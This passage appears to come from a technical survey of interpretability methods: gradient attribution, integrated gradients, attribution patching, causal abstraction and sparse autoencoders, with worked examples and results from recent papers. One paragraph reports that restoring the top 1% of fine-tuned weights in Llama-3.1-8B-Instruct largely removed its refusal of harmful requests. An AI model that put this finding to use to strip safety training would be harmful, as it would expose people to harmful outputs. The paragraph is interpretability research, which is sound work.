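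The evidence for the truth direction is weaker. Removing it changed far more answers than removing random latents, so it does affect Gemma's answers. But Tiwari and colleagues only removed the direction and did not swap its value between true and false statements. When they removed the 16 shared latents on a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False". If the model looked up whether a statement is true and then reported the opposite, swapping the truth values of a true and a false statement should reverse both answers.

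## Gradient attribution and the evidence from derivatives

Unlike any probe, gradient attribution can distinguish the example network from its twin, which computes its output from h2 instead of h1. This is because the derivative of the output with respect to an activation depends on all the computation between the two. On the input (0, 0), the derivatives of the output with respect to h1, h2 and h3 are 1, 0 and 1 in the original network, and 0, 1 and 1 in the twin.

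A derivative describes an intervention. Write c(h) again for the output that the later layers compute from the activation h. To find the derivative with respect to unit i, one raises hᵢ by a small amount ε, leaves the layer's other units alone, recomputes the output, and divides the change by ε:

∂c/∂hᵢ = limit of [c(h with hᵢ + ε in place of hᵢ) − c(h)] / ε as ε goes to 0

The derivative of the output with respect to hᵢ measures a causal effect rather than a correlation. In the original network, h2 predicts the output perfectly, yet the derivative with respect to h2 is 0. The derivative is exact only for an infinitesimal change at one particular input, so it doesn't guarantee what a larger change would do. It also doesn't provide a high-level variable for interpreting a change in hᵢ.

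### Four scores built from derivatives

The plain gradient scores each unit by its derivative. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the unit's own value, so a unit at zero scores zero:

hᵢ · ∂c/∂hᵢ

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an interchange intervention without running it. If h is the base activation and s is the source activation, the predicted change in output from giving unit i its source value is:

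(sᵢ − hᵢ) · ∂c/∂hᵢ, with the derivative taken at h

The prediction assumes that the output changes linearly from hᵢ to sᵢ. Edge attribution patching applies the same linear approximation to a connection between two components. It multiplies the change in what the sending component passes on by the derivative of the output with respect to the receiving component's input.

Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the derivative at one point with its average along a straight line from a baseline activation h′ to h:

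IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂c/∂hᵢ (h′ + δ(h − h′)) dδ

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few dozen points on the line, and they often use a baseline of all zeros.

These scores are attractive because they are fast to compute. Interchange interventions need a separate run of the network for every component, while one backward pass, the computation used to train networks, gives the derivatives for all components at once. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) weigh this speed against the risk that gradient methods miss the components that matter causally.

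The example network shows how they can miss them. On the input (1, 1), its activation is (2, 2, 0) and its output is 1. The source is (0, 0), and its activation, (0, 0, 0), is also the baseline for IG.

| Score | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured change after exchanging the unit | −1 | 0 | 0 |

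The gradient is 0 for h1, which the network uses, and 1 for h3, which is the same for every input. Both gradients are correct, since a small change to h3 would change the output, while a small change to h1 would not because min(1, h1) is flat once h1 exceeds 1. Gradient times input gives h3 an attribution of 0, but leaves nothing to explain an output of 1.

Attribution patching predicts no change when S goes from 2 to 0, but the true change is −1. It can also overestimate a change. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), the derivative for h1 is 1 and the predicted change is 2, but the output rises only from 0 to 1.

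IG gets h1 right because its line passes through the region where h1 matters. The derivative is 1 on the half of the line where h1 is below 1 and 0 on the other half, so the average is ½, and ½ times 2 is 1. (The sign is opposite to the measured change because IG runs from the baseline to the input, while the exchange goes the other way.)

The plain gradient also can't be derived from causal abstraction, although the framework can express it as an intervention on the network. The variable S takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, so lowering h1 from 2 to 1.999 matches no intervention on S, and the counting algorithm predicts nothing about it. Attribution patching has a better claim to being derivable, since it estimates, with little compute, an intervention that is derivable.

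### Completeness and interchange interventions

IG has a property called completeness. The scores of all the units add up to the difference in output between the activation and the baseline:

Σ IGᵢ = c(h) − c(h′)

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) derive this from the gradient theorem in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Let γ(δ) be a path from h′ at δ = 0 to h at δ = 1. By the chain rule, the output c changes along the path at the rate Σ ∂c/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dδ. The integral of this rate over the path is the total change in output, and the integral of the term for unit i is that unit's score. On a straight line, dγᵢ/dδ is the constant hᵢ − h′ᵢ, which gives the formula for IG.

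Geiger and colleagues use completeness to connect IG to causal abstraction. They take the source activation s as the baseline and rearrange:

c(s) = c(h) − Σ IGᵢ

The left-hand side is the network's output after an interchange intervention that replaces the whole activation vector. In the example it is 1 − (1 + 0 + 0) = 0, which is what the counting algorithm outputs when S is 0. With a high-level model and an alignment map, a researcher could in principle run an entire causal abstraction analysis by computing integrals. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to do so, because running the network once gives the same number more efficiently.

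The result holds for the sum of the scores but not for each score. Suppose the output is h1 × h2, the activation is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). On the straight line between them, both units equal δ, which runs from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to h1 is h2, which also equals δ and averages ½, so IG gives h1 a score of ½, and by symmetry h2 gets the same. But exchanging either unit alone for its baseline value takes the output from 1 to 0, a change of twice its score. If the activation is instead (0, 0) and the baseline (1, 1), IG gives each unit −½, although exchanging either one alone changes nothing.

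The scores in the earlier example were correct for each unit because min(1, h1) + h3 is a sum of separate terms, so no unit's effect depends on another's value. When units interact, completeness does not determine how to divide the total, since every path from baseline to activation satisfies it. In the product h1·h2, for example, h2 gets all the credit if h1 rises from 0 to 1 before h2 moves, and h1 gets it all if h2 rises first.

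IG is exact for a single unit if only that unit moves along the line and the others stay at their values on the base input. In the product, h2 then stays at 1, so the derivative for h1 is 1 throughout and IG gives the full 1. However, this requires a separate integral for every unit, so IG is no longer faster than the intervention it reproduces.

### Causes in the data and causes in the network

Michiels and colleagues put the freedom to choose a path to a different use. Suppose one gene regulates another, and a network predicts a cell's state from the regulated gene alone. IG gives the regulator a score of zero. This is correct for the network, because editing the regulator's value in the input does not change the prediction. But a biologist may want to know what would happen if the regulator were changed in the cell.

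Michiels and colleagues add a causal graph over the inputs and a second model that predicts each input from its causes. When an input changes along the path, they credit its causes with the part of the change that the second model predicts, and the input itself with the rest. If the regulator fully determines the other gene, the regulator receives all the credit. On synthetic data with known causal effects, the resulting ranking matched those effects better than rankings from the other attribution methods they tested. The causal graph has to come from outside the network.

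Under stronger assumptions, derivatives can help find such a graph. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) considers a model that predicts the next values of several time series from their past. It proves that a past value directly causes a later one exactly when the squared derivative of the later value's log-probability with respect to the past value, averaged over the data, is positive. The proof assumes that no cause acts instantaneously, that the model's input reaches back far enough to include every cause, that hidden factors create no false links, and that no effects cancel exactly. The theorem is about the process that generated the data and doesn't identify variables inside the transformer.

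### Sanity checks and an impossibility theorem

Researchers had doubts about gradient attribution well before they applied it to language models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an image classifier's decision. The paper replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, because a map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Maps of the plain gradient did change. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, still produced much the same map after the upper layers had been randomized. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image can also mislead viewers, because the object's outline remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

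Passing this check shows that a score depends on the network's weights, but not that it predicts the effect of an intervention. In the example, the plain gradient for h1 is 0 even though it depends on the weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. IG qualifies, and so does SHAP, a method based on game theory. As Arora and colleagues summarise it, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to changes near a given input. The theorem also assumes a rich enough class of possible models, which neural networks satisfy.

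The case of a single input shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Completeness forces the score to be 1. One function with these values rises steadily. Another climbs to 2 at x = ½ and then falls back to 1. At x = 1, a small increase in x raises the output of the first function and lowers the output of the second, yet the score is the same for both. (With several inputs completeness fixes only the total, so the theorem needs linearity as well.)

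This is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' result, because the two functions agree at both ends of the line and the score correctly gives the effect of exchanging x = 1 for x = 0. The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail, but not that they do fail on the networks people train. To find out how often they fail on such networks, one has to compare scores with measured effects.

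### Large changes and flat regions

Attribution patching failed in the example because h1 was at a point where the output was flat. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports what looks like the same failure in trained transformers. The first test used five training runs of a two-layer transformer that reads strings of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. McCann replaced each of ten components with its average value and compared the measured change in the network's loss with the change that attribution patching predicted. The correlations for the five runs were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of them a higher predicted change tended to go with a lower measured change.

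On Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation between predicted and actual effects across its six blocks was 0.05, and the predictions were ten to a hundred times too small. McCann attributes this to gradients becoming small and noisy once training has converged, while removing a component is a large change. That is plausible, but convergence only ensures a small average gradient with respect to the weights, not with respect to activations. The Pythia test also has only six data points, drawn from eight passages of text.

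IG scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects on Pythia and above 0.9995 on every bracket run. McCann moved one component at a time between its average and its actual value. By completeness, the IG score then equals the measured effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral with 32 points, so these correlations are not evidence that IG reveals anything about the mechanism. McCann acknowledges this and calls the test a sanity check.

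### Matching the score to the intervention

The closest agreement between a fast score and measured effects comes from a model of a fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of the connections in a real fly's brain, and its developers trained the remaining parameters to estimate motion in video. The model has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another, few enough to intervene on every one. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, intervened on each class in ten trained versions of the model and measured the effects on the responses to an ordinary moving grating and to one whose contrast keeps inverting.

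Dhawan replaced the signal through each connection with zero, with its average over other videos, or with the signal recorded while the model was responding to the other grating. The last replacement is an interchange intervention. The effect of each replacement depends on what it removes. For example, silencing a connection that carries a large constant signal may have a large effect, while substituting the average may have none, because the average is the same constant.

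A derivative-based score therefore has to account for the signal that replaces the original one. For edge attribution patching, Dhawan subtracts the estimated effect of the replacement signal from the estimated effect of silencing the connection. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured effects, where 1 means that both put the 604 connections in the same order.

| Score built for | Effect measured with | Edge patching, ordinary | Edge patching, inverting | IG, ordinary | IG, inverting |
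|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.777 | 0.614 |
| Silence | Average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| Average | Average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.565 | 0.385 |
| Silence | Other grating | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.218 | −0.061 |
| Other grating | Other grating | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.638 | 0.118 |

A first-order score predicts the effects of interchange interventions well when it includes the matching correction. Without the correction, the score appears almost useless, although it still identifies the most important connections reasonably well. Even the best version's top 20 included only about 13 of the 20 most influential connections.

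Edge patching beats IG in every matched comparison, which is surprising given how the two did on Pythia. The likely reason is the problem with h1 × h2, since Dhawan's version of IG changes all 604 connections together along one path, while the experiment changes one connection at a time. The IG scores add up to the total change with a typical error of about half a percent of the original response, but they divide that change badly among the connections. Edge patching also has an easier task here than in McCann's tests, because changing one of 604 connections is a much smaller change than changing one of six blocks. The figures for the inverting grating are less certain, because in six of the ten models that response is about 2% of the ordinary one or less, and dividing by it makes small errors large.

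Even accurate scores for single connections do not explain how the model works. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, silenced the rest, and checked whether the model still responded as before to at least six of eight clips. Meeting that threshold typically required 320 of the 604 connections, even when Dhawan ranked them by their measured effects. Ranking them by edge patching required all 604.

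### Scores for a different quantity

Some comparisons report almost no agreement between attribution scores and interventions, but the two measure different things. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. A reward model's final activation is the sum of what each layer's attention and MLP blocks write into it, and the rating is a weighted sum of that activation, so the rating can be split into one contribution per block. This method, direct linear attribution, amounts to gradient times input along the direct path from a block to the rating, and it ignores the block's effects through later layers.

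Nadaf compared the contributions attributed to 64 blocks with the effects of an intervention that replaced each block's activations on a preferred answer with its activations on a rejected one. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. On one pair of answers about helpfulness, the top three blocks by attribution were the MLPs of the last three layers, while the top three by intervention were both blocks of the first layer and the MLP of the second.

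An early block acts mostly through the layers that follow it, so direct attribution would miss most of its effect. This does not explain the near-zero effects of the late blocks. Nadaf suggests that parallel pathways compensate when a block changes, but only a normalisation step follows the last MLP, so nothing there could compensate. Perhaps that block contributes about equally to the ratings of both answers, so exchanging it would have little effect. This comparison uses only three of the roughly 695 answer pairs that the paper evaluates per model.

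Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the latents of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. They used three attribution methods to score each latent's influence on a probe. SHAP gives each latent its average contribution over all the orders in which the latents could be added. The other two methods were integrated gradients and gradient times input, measured from an average baseline. They then raised each latent in GPT-2 Small and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

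Agreement among attribution methods is evidently a poor substitute for an intervention. For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effect were only 0.20 to 0.28, and they did not predict its direction at all.

The experiment is less informative about whether derivatives are at fault, because the scores describe the probe while the interventions were made on the language model. All three methods give the same score for the linear probe, and that score is exactly right about the probe, but its correlation with the size of the effects on GPT-2 was only 0.26. The error must therefore come from the difference between the probe and the model, or between the change the score describes and the one the experimenters made, rather than from the attribution method.

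The results on direction point to the latter. A latent's linear score, averaged over reviews, is the probe's weight times the difference between the latent's averages in two samples of reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance, and the score's correlation with the measured direction was −0.05. The probe weight alone, which predicts the effect of raising a latent by a fixed amount, had a correlation of 0.41.

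Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change in sentiment. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the scores identified the affected latents well above chance (0.79, where chance is 0.5). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the scores did little better than chance (0.52). They suspect that a deletion shifts many latents by amounts too small to detect.

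### Learning scores from interventions

Attribution patching needs pairs of prompts, and a researcher's choice of pairs can change which components score highly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to avoid using pairs. For each prompt, they average the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights over several paraphrases, so that effects of wording tend to cancel. In each layer, they then find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averaged gradients across prompts. A component scores highly if it has a large share of those directions, relative to its size, and if the layer's gradients point the same way for different prompts.

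On twelve tasks in two small language models, the rankings matched or beat those from edge attribution patching. The test replaced the top-ranked components' activations with those from altered prompts and measured how quickly performance changed, so the evidence for the method still comes from interventions on pairs of prompts.

Arora and colleagues take the opposite approach and build interventions into the scoring. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, gives every component a score and converts the scores into weights α between 0 and 1. Each component then takes a mixture of its ordinary value and its value on a source input:

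new value = α · ordinary value + (1 − α) · source value

When α is 0, this is a full interchange intervention. At each training step, the method draws a random number k and sets the weights to sum to k, with the largest weights going to the highest-scoring components. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the network keeps giving the base input's answer. Because k varies, the single ranking it produces has to work for both small and large sets of components.

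This places gradient attribution among methods based on interventions. According to Arora and colleagues, the gradient at the first training step is equivalent to gradient times input, and the scores after one step are on average equivalent to a weighted form of IG. Further steps can correct errors in those scores because the method keeps measuring the output as many components change together. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the scores only rank components and need not add up to a particular total. The training target matches the causal question better than completeness does, but it includes no intermediate variable. So unlike distributed alignment search, the method identifies only which components preserve an answer, not what they represent.

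Arora and colleagues also used the method to find which weight changes from fine-tuning cause Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. When they restored the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before fine-tuning, the model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score for following ordinary instructions fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. When they instead chose 1% of the weights with expected gradients, a variant of IG that averages over sampled points, the compliance score was 59.5 and the score for ordinary instructions was 47.5.

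## Sparse autoencoders and the evidence from reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents from unlabelled activations, without the predefined concept that a probe needs or the output that gradient attribution explains. The researcher works out afterwards what each latent stands for. In terms of causal abstraction, an SAE proposes candidates for the parts of a network that an alignment map could assign to high-level variables.

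Such proposals are useful because networks appear to represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Concepts then have to share units, and no rotation of the activations can give each concept its own coordinate. An SAE avoids this limit by using many more latents than the layer has dimensions.

### How an SAE learns its latents

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent values f₁, …, fₘ, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

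- fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)
- ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Latent i reads from the direction wᵢ and writes to the direction dᵢ, while bᵢ is a constant. (Most SAEs also add a constant vector in the decoder.) Training adjusts both parts by gradient descent to minimise this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which drives most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets its strength. Training also holds each dᵢ at length 1, because otherwise shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

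In the running example, an SAE needs only one latent because the four activations lie on one line. If the encoder and decoder both use the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and add no constants, the latent is √2 · S and the decoder reconstructs (S, S, 0) exactly.

No other decoder direction would work, because the reconstruction must have h1 equal to h2 and h3 equal to 0. The encoder is less constrained. It could read h2 alone, with weights (0, √2, 0), and the latent would have exactly the same values. A latent is safer to intervene on than an unregularised probe such as (1, 0, 5), because a decoder that wrote anything to h3 would raise the reconstruction error.

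The sparsity penalty also shrinks the latents. With λ = 0.42, the loss in the example is lowest when the latent is about 10% too small, so the SAE reconstructs (2, 2, 0) as (1.8, 1.8, 0). Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in SAEs trained on a small artificial network. Bal kept each SAE's choice of active latents and re-optimised only their sizes. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the active latents grew by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input. Their latents did not change size on average under the same procedure.

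### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE has thousands of numbered latents. To label one, researchers usually show a language model the texts on which the latent is most active and ask for a description. A second language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe how this check can fail. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on one token in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither, so a label that mentions only Socrates would pass. Average scores can also mislead, because some latents contribute far more than others. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of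 7.8% of the total activation on an input. In some SAEs, the latents that contributed most were also the hardest to interpret.

Even an accurate label only describes when a latent is active. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs can get high interpretability scores on transformers with random weights. These transformers haven't learned any algorithm, so the scores must come largely from patterns in the text that the random layers preserve. A high score therefore cannot establish that a latent belongs to a learned computation, though the labels may still be accurate for a trained network.

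### What the training objective leaves out

An SAE's loss depends on the activations and not on what later layers do with them, so the argument that a probe cannot show that the network uses a piece of information applies to SAEs too. If the example network's output rule became "output h3", the activations would not change, so the same SAE would still be optimal and its latent would deserve the same label. But the latent writes only to h1 and h2, so changing it could no longer affect the output.

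Perfect reconstruction would support one causal claim, that the latents together carry everything the later layers receive, because the network would give the same outputs if it ran on ĥ instead of h. With any reconstruction error, the outputs are no longer guaranteed to match. If activations barely vary along a direction, an SAE can leave that direction out with almost no increase in its loss, even if the network's output depends heavily on it.

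Some SAEs are an exception because their training includes the later layers. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs end to end by running the rest of the network on the reconstruction and penalising any difference from the original output. In the example, the single latent that preserves all four outputs with the lowest training loss writes only to h1 and does not reconstruct h2. If the network outputs h3 instead, the best SAE has no active latents.

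End-to-end training therefore distinguishes the two networks, but it can still produce an SAE that misrepresents how a network works. An SAE with two latents could reproduce all four original outputs by writing only to h3, which never varies on real inputs. One latent would add S to h3, and the other would subtract 1 when S is 2. This solution has a higher penalty than the latent along h1, but the outputs alone do not rule it out. The objective also contains no high-level variable, so it tests only whether the latents jointly preserve behaviour, not what any of them represents.

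### From latents to high-level variables

Geiger and colleagues fit SAEs into causal abstraction by treating them as a change of coordinates, which they call a bijective translation. Every activation corresponds to exactly one list of latent values, and the decoder recovers the activation from that list. An experimenter could then swap the values of individual latents between inputs, as distributed alignment search swaps coordinates after a rotation.

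An SAE is a bijective translation only if its reconstruction error is zero. Geiger and colleagues note that it never is in practice, so they class SAEs as approximate transformations of the network. The error affects test results. In the example, if the latent is 10% too small, the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), exchanging the latent produces the activation (0.9, 0.9, 0), and the network outputs 0.9 where the counting algorithm outputs 1.

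The network also outputs 0.9 when run on the unedited reconstruction for (1, 0). Comparing an edited reconstruction with the original activation therefore measures the effect of the SAE's error along with that of the edit. Experimenters can avoid this by using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, or by adding the original error back after the edit.

Even if an SAE reconstructed real activations with zero error, changes to its latents could be hard to interpret. An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so many lists of latent values decode to the same activation. Changing one latent while holding the rest fixed can create a list that the encoder would not produce for any activation, and such a list has no clear high-level meaning.

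A change of coordinates also doesn't identify which latents represent S. Geiger and colleagues describe two ways to find them. One is to train a linear probe to predict S from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the latents whose weights remain nonzero. This method uses only correlations, so it would select the same latent even if the network's output were h3.

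The alternative, differential binary masking, uses interventions. Like Matryoshka Attribution, it mixes base and source values in proportions learned by gradient descent, but it mixes the values of latents, and its target is the output that the high-level model predicts. The final mask separates the latents to exchange in full from those to leave unchanged. If the network's output were h3, no mask would change it, so the training would not favor selecting the latent.

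Masking can be derived from the definition of causal abstraction for the same reason DAS can. SAE training can be expressed in terms of causal abstraction but not derived from the definition, which doesn't require reconstruction or sparsity. Training an SAE and then masking its features amounts to searching for an alignment among directions that the training has already fixed.

Such an interventional search can select thousands of latents for one concept, including many that rarely matter. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used masking to find the latents that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, needs to recall which country a city is in. One SAE had about 65,000 latents, and the mask selected 12,900 of them, a fifth. It selected 2,828 and 3,654 from two other types of SAE of the same size. Between 40% and 59% of the selected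 latents had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the contexts tested.

### Why low loss does not fix the latents

Reconstruction error alone cannot establish what a particular SAE latent represents. Applying an invertible transformation to the latents after encoding and reversing it before decoding leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but each new latent may mix several old ones. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder with one latent for speech and another for music. An equally accurate autoencoder could blend the two across several latents.

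The sparsity penalty excludes most of these mixtures, but not all. In the example, two identical latents, each with half the original's value, could replace the single latent without changing the reconstruction or the penalty. On the input (1, 1), removing one of the two lowers h1 from 2 to 1 and leaves the output at 1, whereas removing the original latent would change the output to 0. Two SAEs with the same loss can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a latent matters.

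The penalty can also favour one latent for a mixture of concepts over a separate latent for each. Suppose a network represents two concepts along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. On an input that contains both, two separate latents have a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. If the concepts usually occur together in the training data, the combined latent gives a lower loss, even if later layers use the concepts separately.

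Bal's artificial network shows that reconstruction error can be misleading. The network is trained to compress 32 input features, most of them zero on any given input, into eight dimensions and then recover them. It learned to represent 22 of the features well, and its direction for each is known exactly. All the SAEs had 128 latents. Bal counted a feature as matched if any latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction, where 1 means the two lie along the same line.

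| SAE | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The TopK SAE with 13 active latents had about 1/34 the reconstruction error of the one with four, but matched only a ninth as many true features. With 13 active latents in an eight-dimensional space, an SAE can reconstruct the activations well by combining directions unrelated to the features. A researcher without access to the true features could not have discovered the poor match from the reconstruction error.

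Joshi and colleagues describe the problem as one of identifiability. Latents are identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, apart from changes in the latents' order and scale. Sparsity does not guarantee this without further assumptions about the data. Sparse shift autoencoders, a method from 2025, train on pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the concepts vary across pairs in sufficiently diverse ways, the method provably recovers them, up to order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

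This guarantee makes the choice of pairs a form of supervision. It also applies to concepts that vary in the data, and these may not be the variables the network uses in its computation.

Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. In experiments on language models published in 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learned different latents when only the random seed changed, and Leask and colleagues found that latents in a smaller SAE can split into more specific ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find a single correct set of units.

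Causal abstraction can accommodate splitting more easily than dependence on the random seed. A high-level model may merge several variables into one, so a coarse latent and its finer parts could both belong to valid descriptions at different levels of detail. This explanation doesn't apply to two SAEs of the same size that differ only in their seed, because they have the same level of detail. If one contains a latent that the other lacks, researchers have to test whether the network uses it.

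### Matched latents that never fire

Bal tested two of the SAEs in the table, the TopK versions with k = 4 and k = 13. The k = 13 SAE counts as degraded because it matched so few features, despite its low error. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the closest decoder direction, presented 500 inputs that contained only that feature, and set the latent to zero. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 latents (77%) never fired on these inputs, so setting them to zero had no effect. In the well-trained SAE (k = 4), 2 of 22 (9%) never fired.

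The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. That is doubtful, because SAEs with these settings matched only 11% of features on average, and Bal names just one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 of the 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had latents that never fired. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) had such latents, as before. These are better estimates of how often a close match is inert, though each comes from a single training run. Matches in the degraded SAE also rose from 11% to 82% under the same settings, which suggests that its results vary a great deal between runs.

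All five inert matches in the second test had the same cause. A network can store two features that rarely occur together as opposite directions along one axis, as Bal's network did with features 1 and 8. The SAE learned a latent whose decoder direction lies along this axis. A latent can't be negative, so this one fired every time for feature 1 and never for feature 8. But Bal's matching rule ignored sign, so it counted the latent as a match for feature 8 too, with a similarity of 0.9997.

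A matching rule that took the sign into account would have rejected these matches, so they are failures of the rule at least as much as of the SAE. Bal reports only the best match for each feature, so we do not know whether another latent fires for feature 8. The cases still show that a latent's decoder direction can match a feature almost perfectly even when its activity does not indicate that the feature is present.

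A researcher could still use the same latent to produce feature 8, though not to detect it. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The encoder never gives a latent a negative value, so no real input would produce this setting.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

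Language models have another kind of silent latent, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. A latent for a general concept can fail to fire on a clear example because a more specific latent already represents the general concept there. For instance, a latent for animals might not fire on the word "dog" if the latent for dogs also adds the animal direction to the reconstruction. Someone who labelled the animal latent using only its most active examples would miss this exception.

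### Removing latents from language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it helps to start with latents whose meaning is easy to check, such as those tied to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, 2026) picked latents whose decoder direction lies much closer to one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) than to any other. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activation and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability.

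Their main tests covered 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 of them, removing single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other latents of similar strength. This is less surprising given how the latents were selected, because a direction close to a token's embedding may affect that token's logit whatever the latent represents. Cho and colleagues repeated the test against controls that were similarly aligned with token embeddings, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

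Most of the effects were small. Removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents for numbers but only 13% of latents for content nouns, by far the largest group. A logit change of 0.1 changes the odds of the token by about 10%. The effects were larger in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was between 0.006 and 0.020 in the earliest quarter of layers and between 0.18 and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing an early latent did more to disturb the layers that followed.

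When Cho and colleagues removed a latent, they also checked how well a token kept its rank among the model's predictions, read off at that layer. For LlamaScope, a published collection of SAEs, the token stayed within twice its former rank in 96% to 98% of cases. For GemmaScope, another collection, the figure was 62% to 71% on the two Gemma-2 models. A high figure suggests that other parts of the activation still carry the token, as in the example with two half-strength latents.

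The contrast between these collections is hard to interpret because the LlamaScope and GemmaScope SAEs were trained on different language models. GemmaScope's figure on a third model, Gemma-3-1B, was 91%. Comparisons within one model are more informative. On 627 matched tokens in two Gemma models, removing latents from BatchTopK SAEs (a variant of TopK) disturbed later layers more than removing GemmaScope latents did. A smaller comparison at one layer varied only the rule that decides which latents are active. There, a TopK SAE's latents had less effect than those of an SAE with the type of rule GemmaScope uses. Cho and colleagues conclude that other parts of the training recipe must matter. So the causal importance of "the latent for this word" depends partly on the SAE, even when the network and the word are the same.

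Hoang and colleagues tested sets of latents in Gemma-2-2B on four tasks that require the model to follow a pattern in the prompt. For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly. They then removed the whole set at the position where the model answers and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, with the average for equally large sets of similarly active latents in brackets. Without removal, accuracy on these examples is 100%.

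| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word that followed an earlier pattern | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Give the label attached to certain trigger words | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
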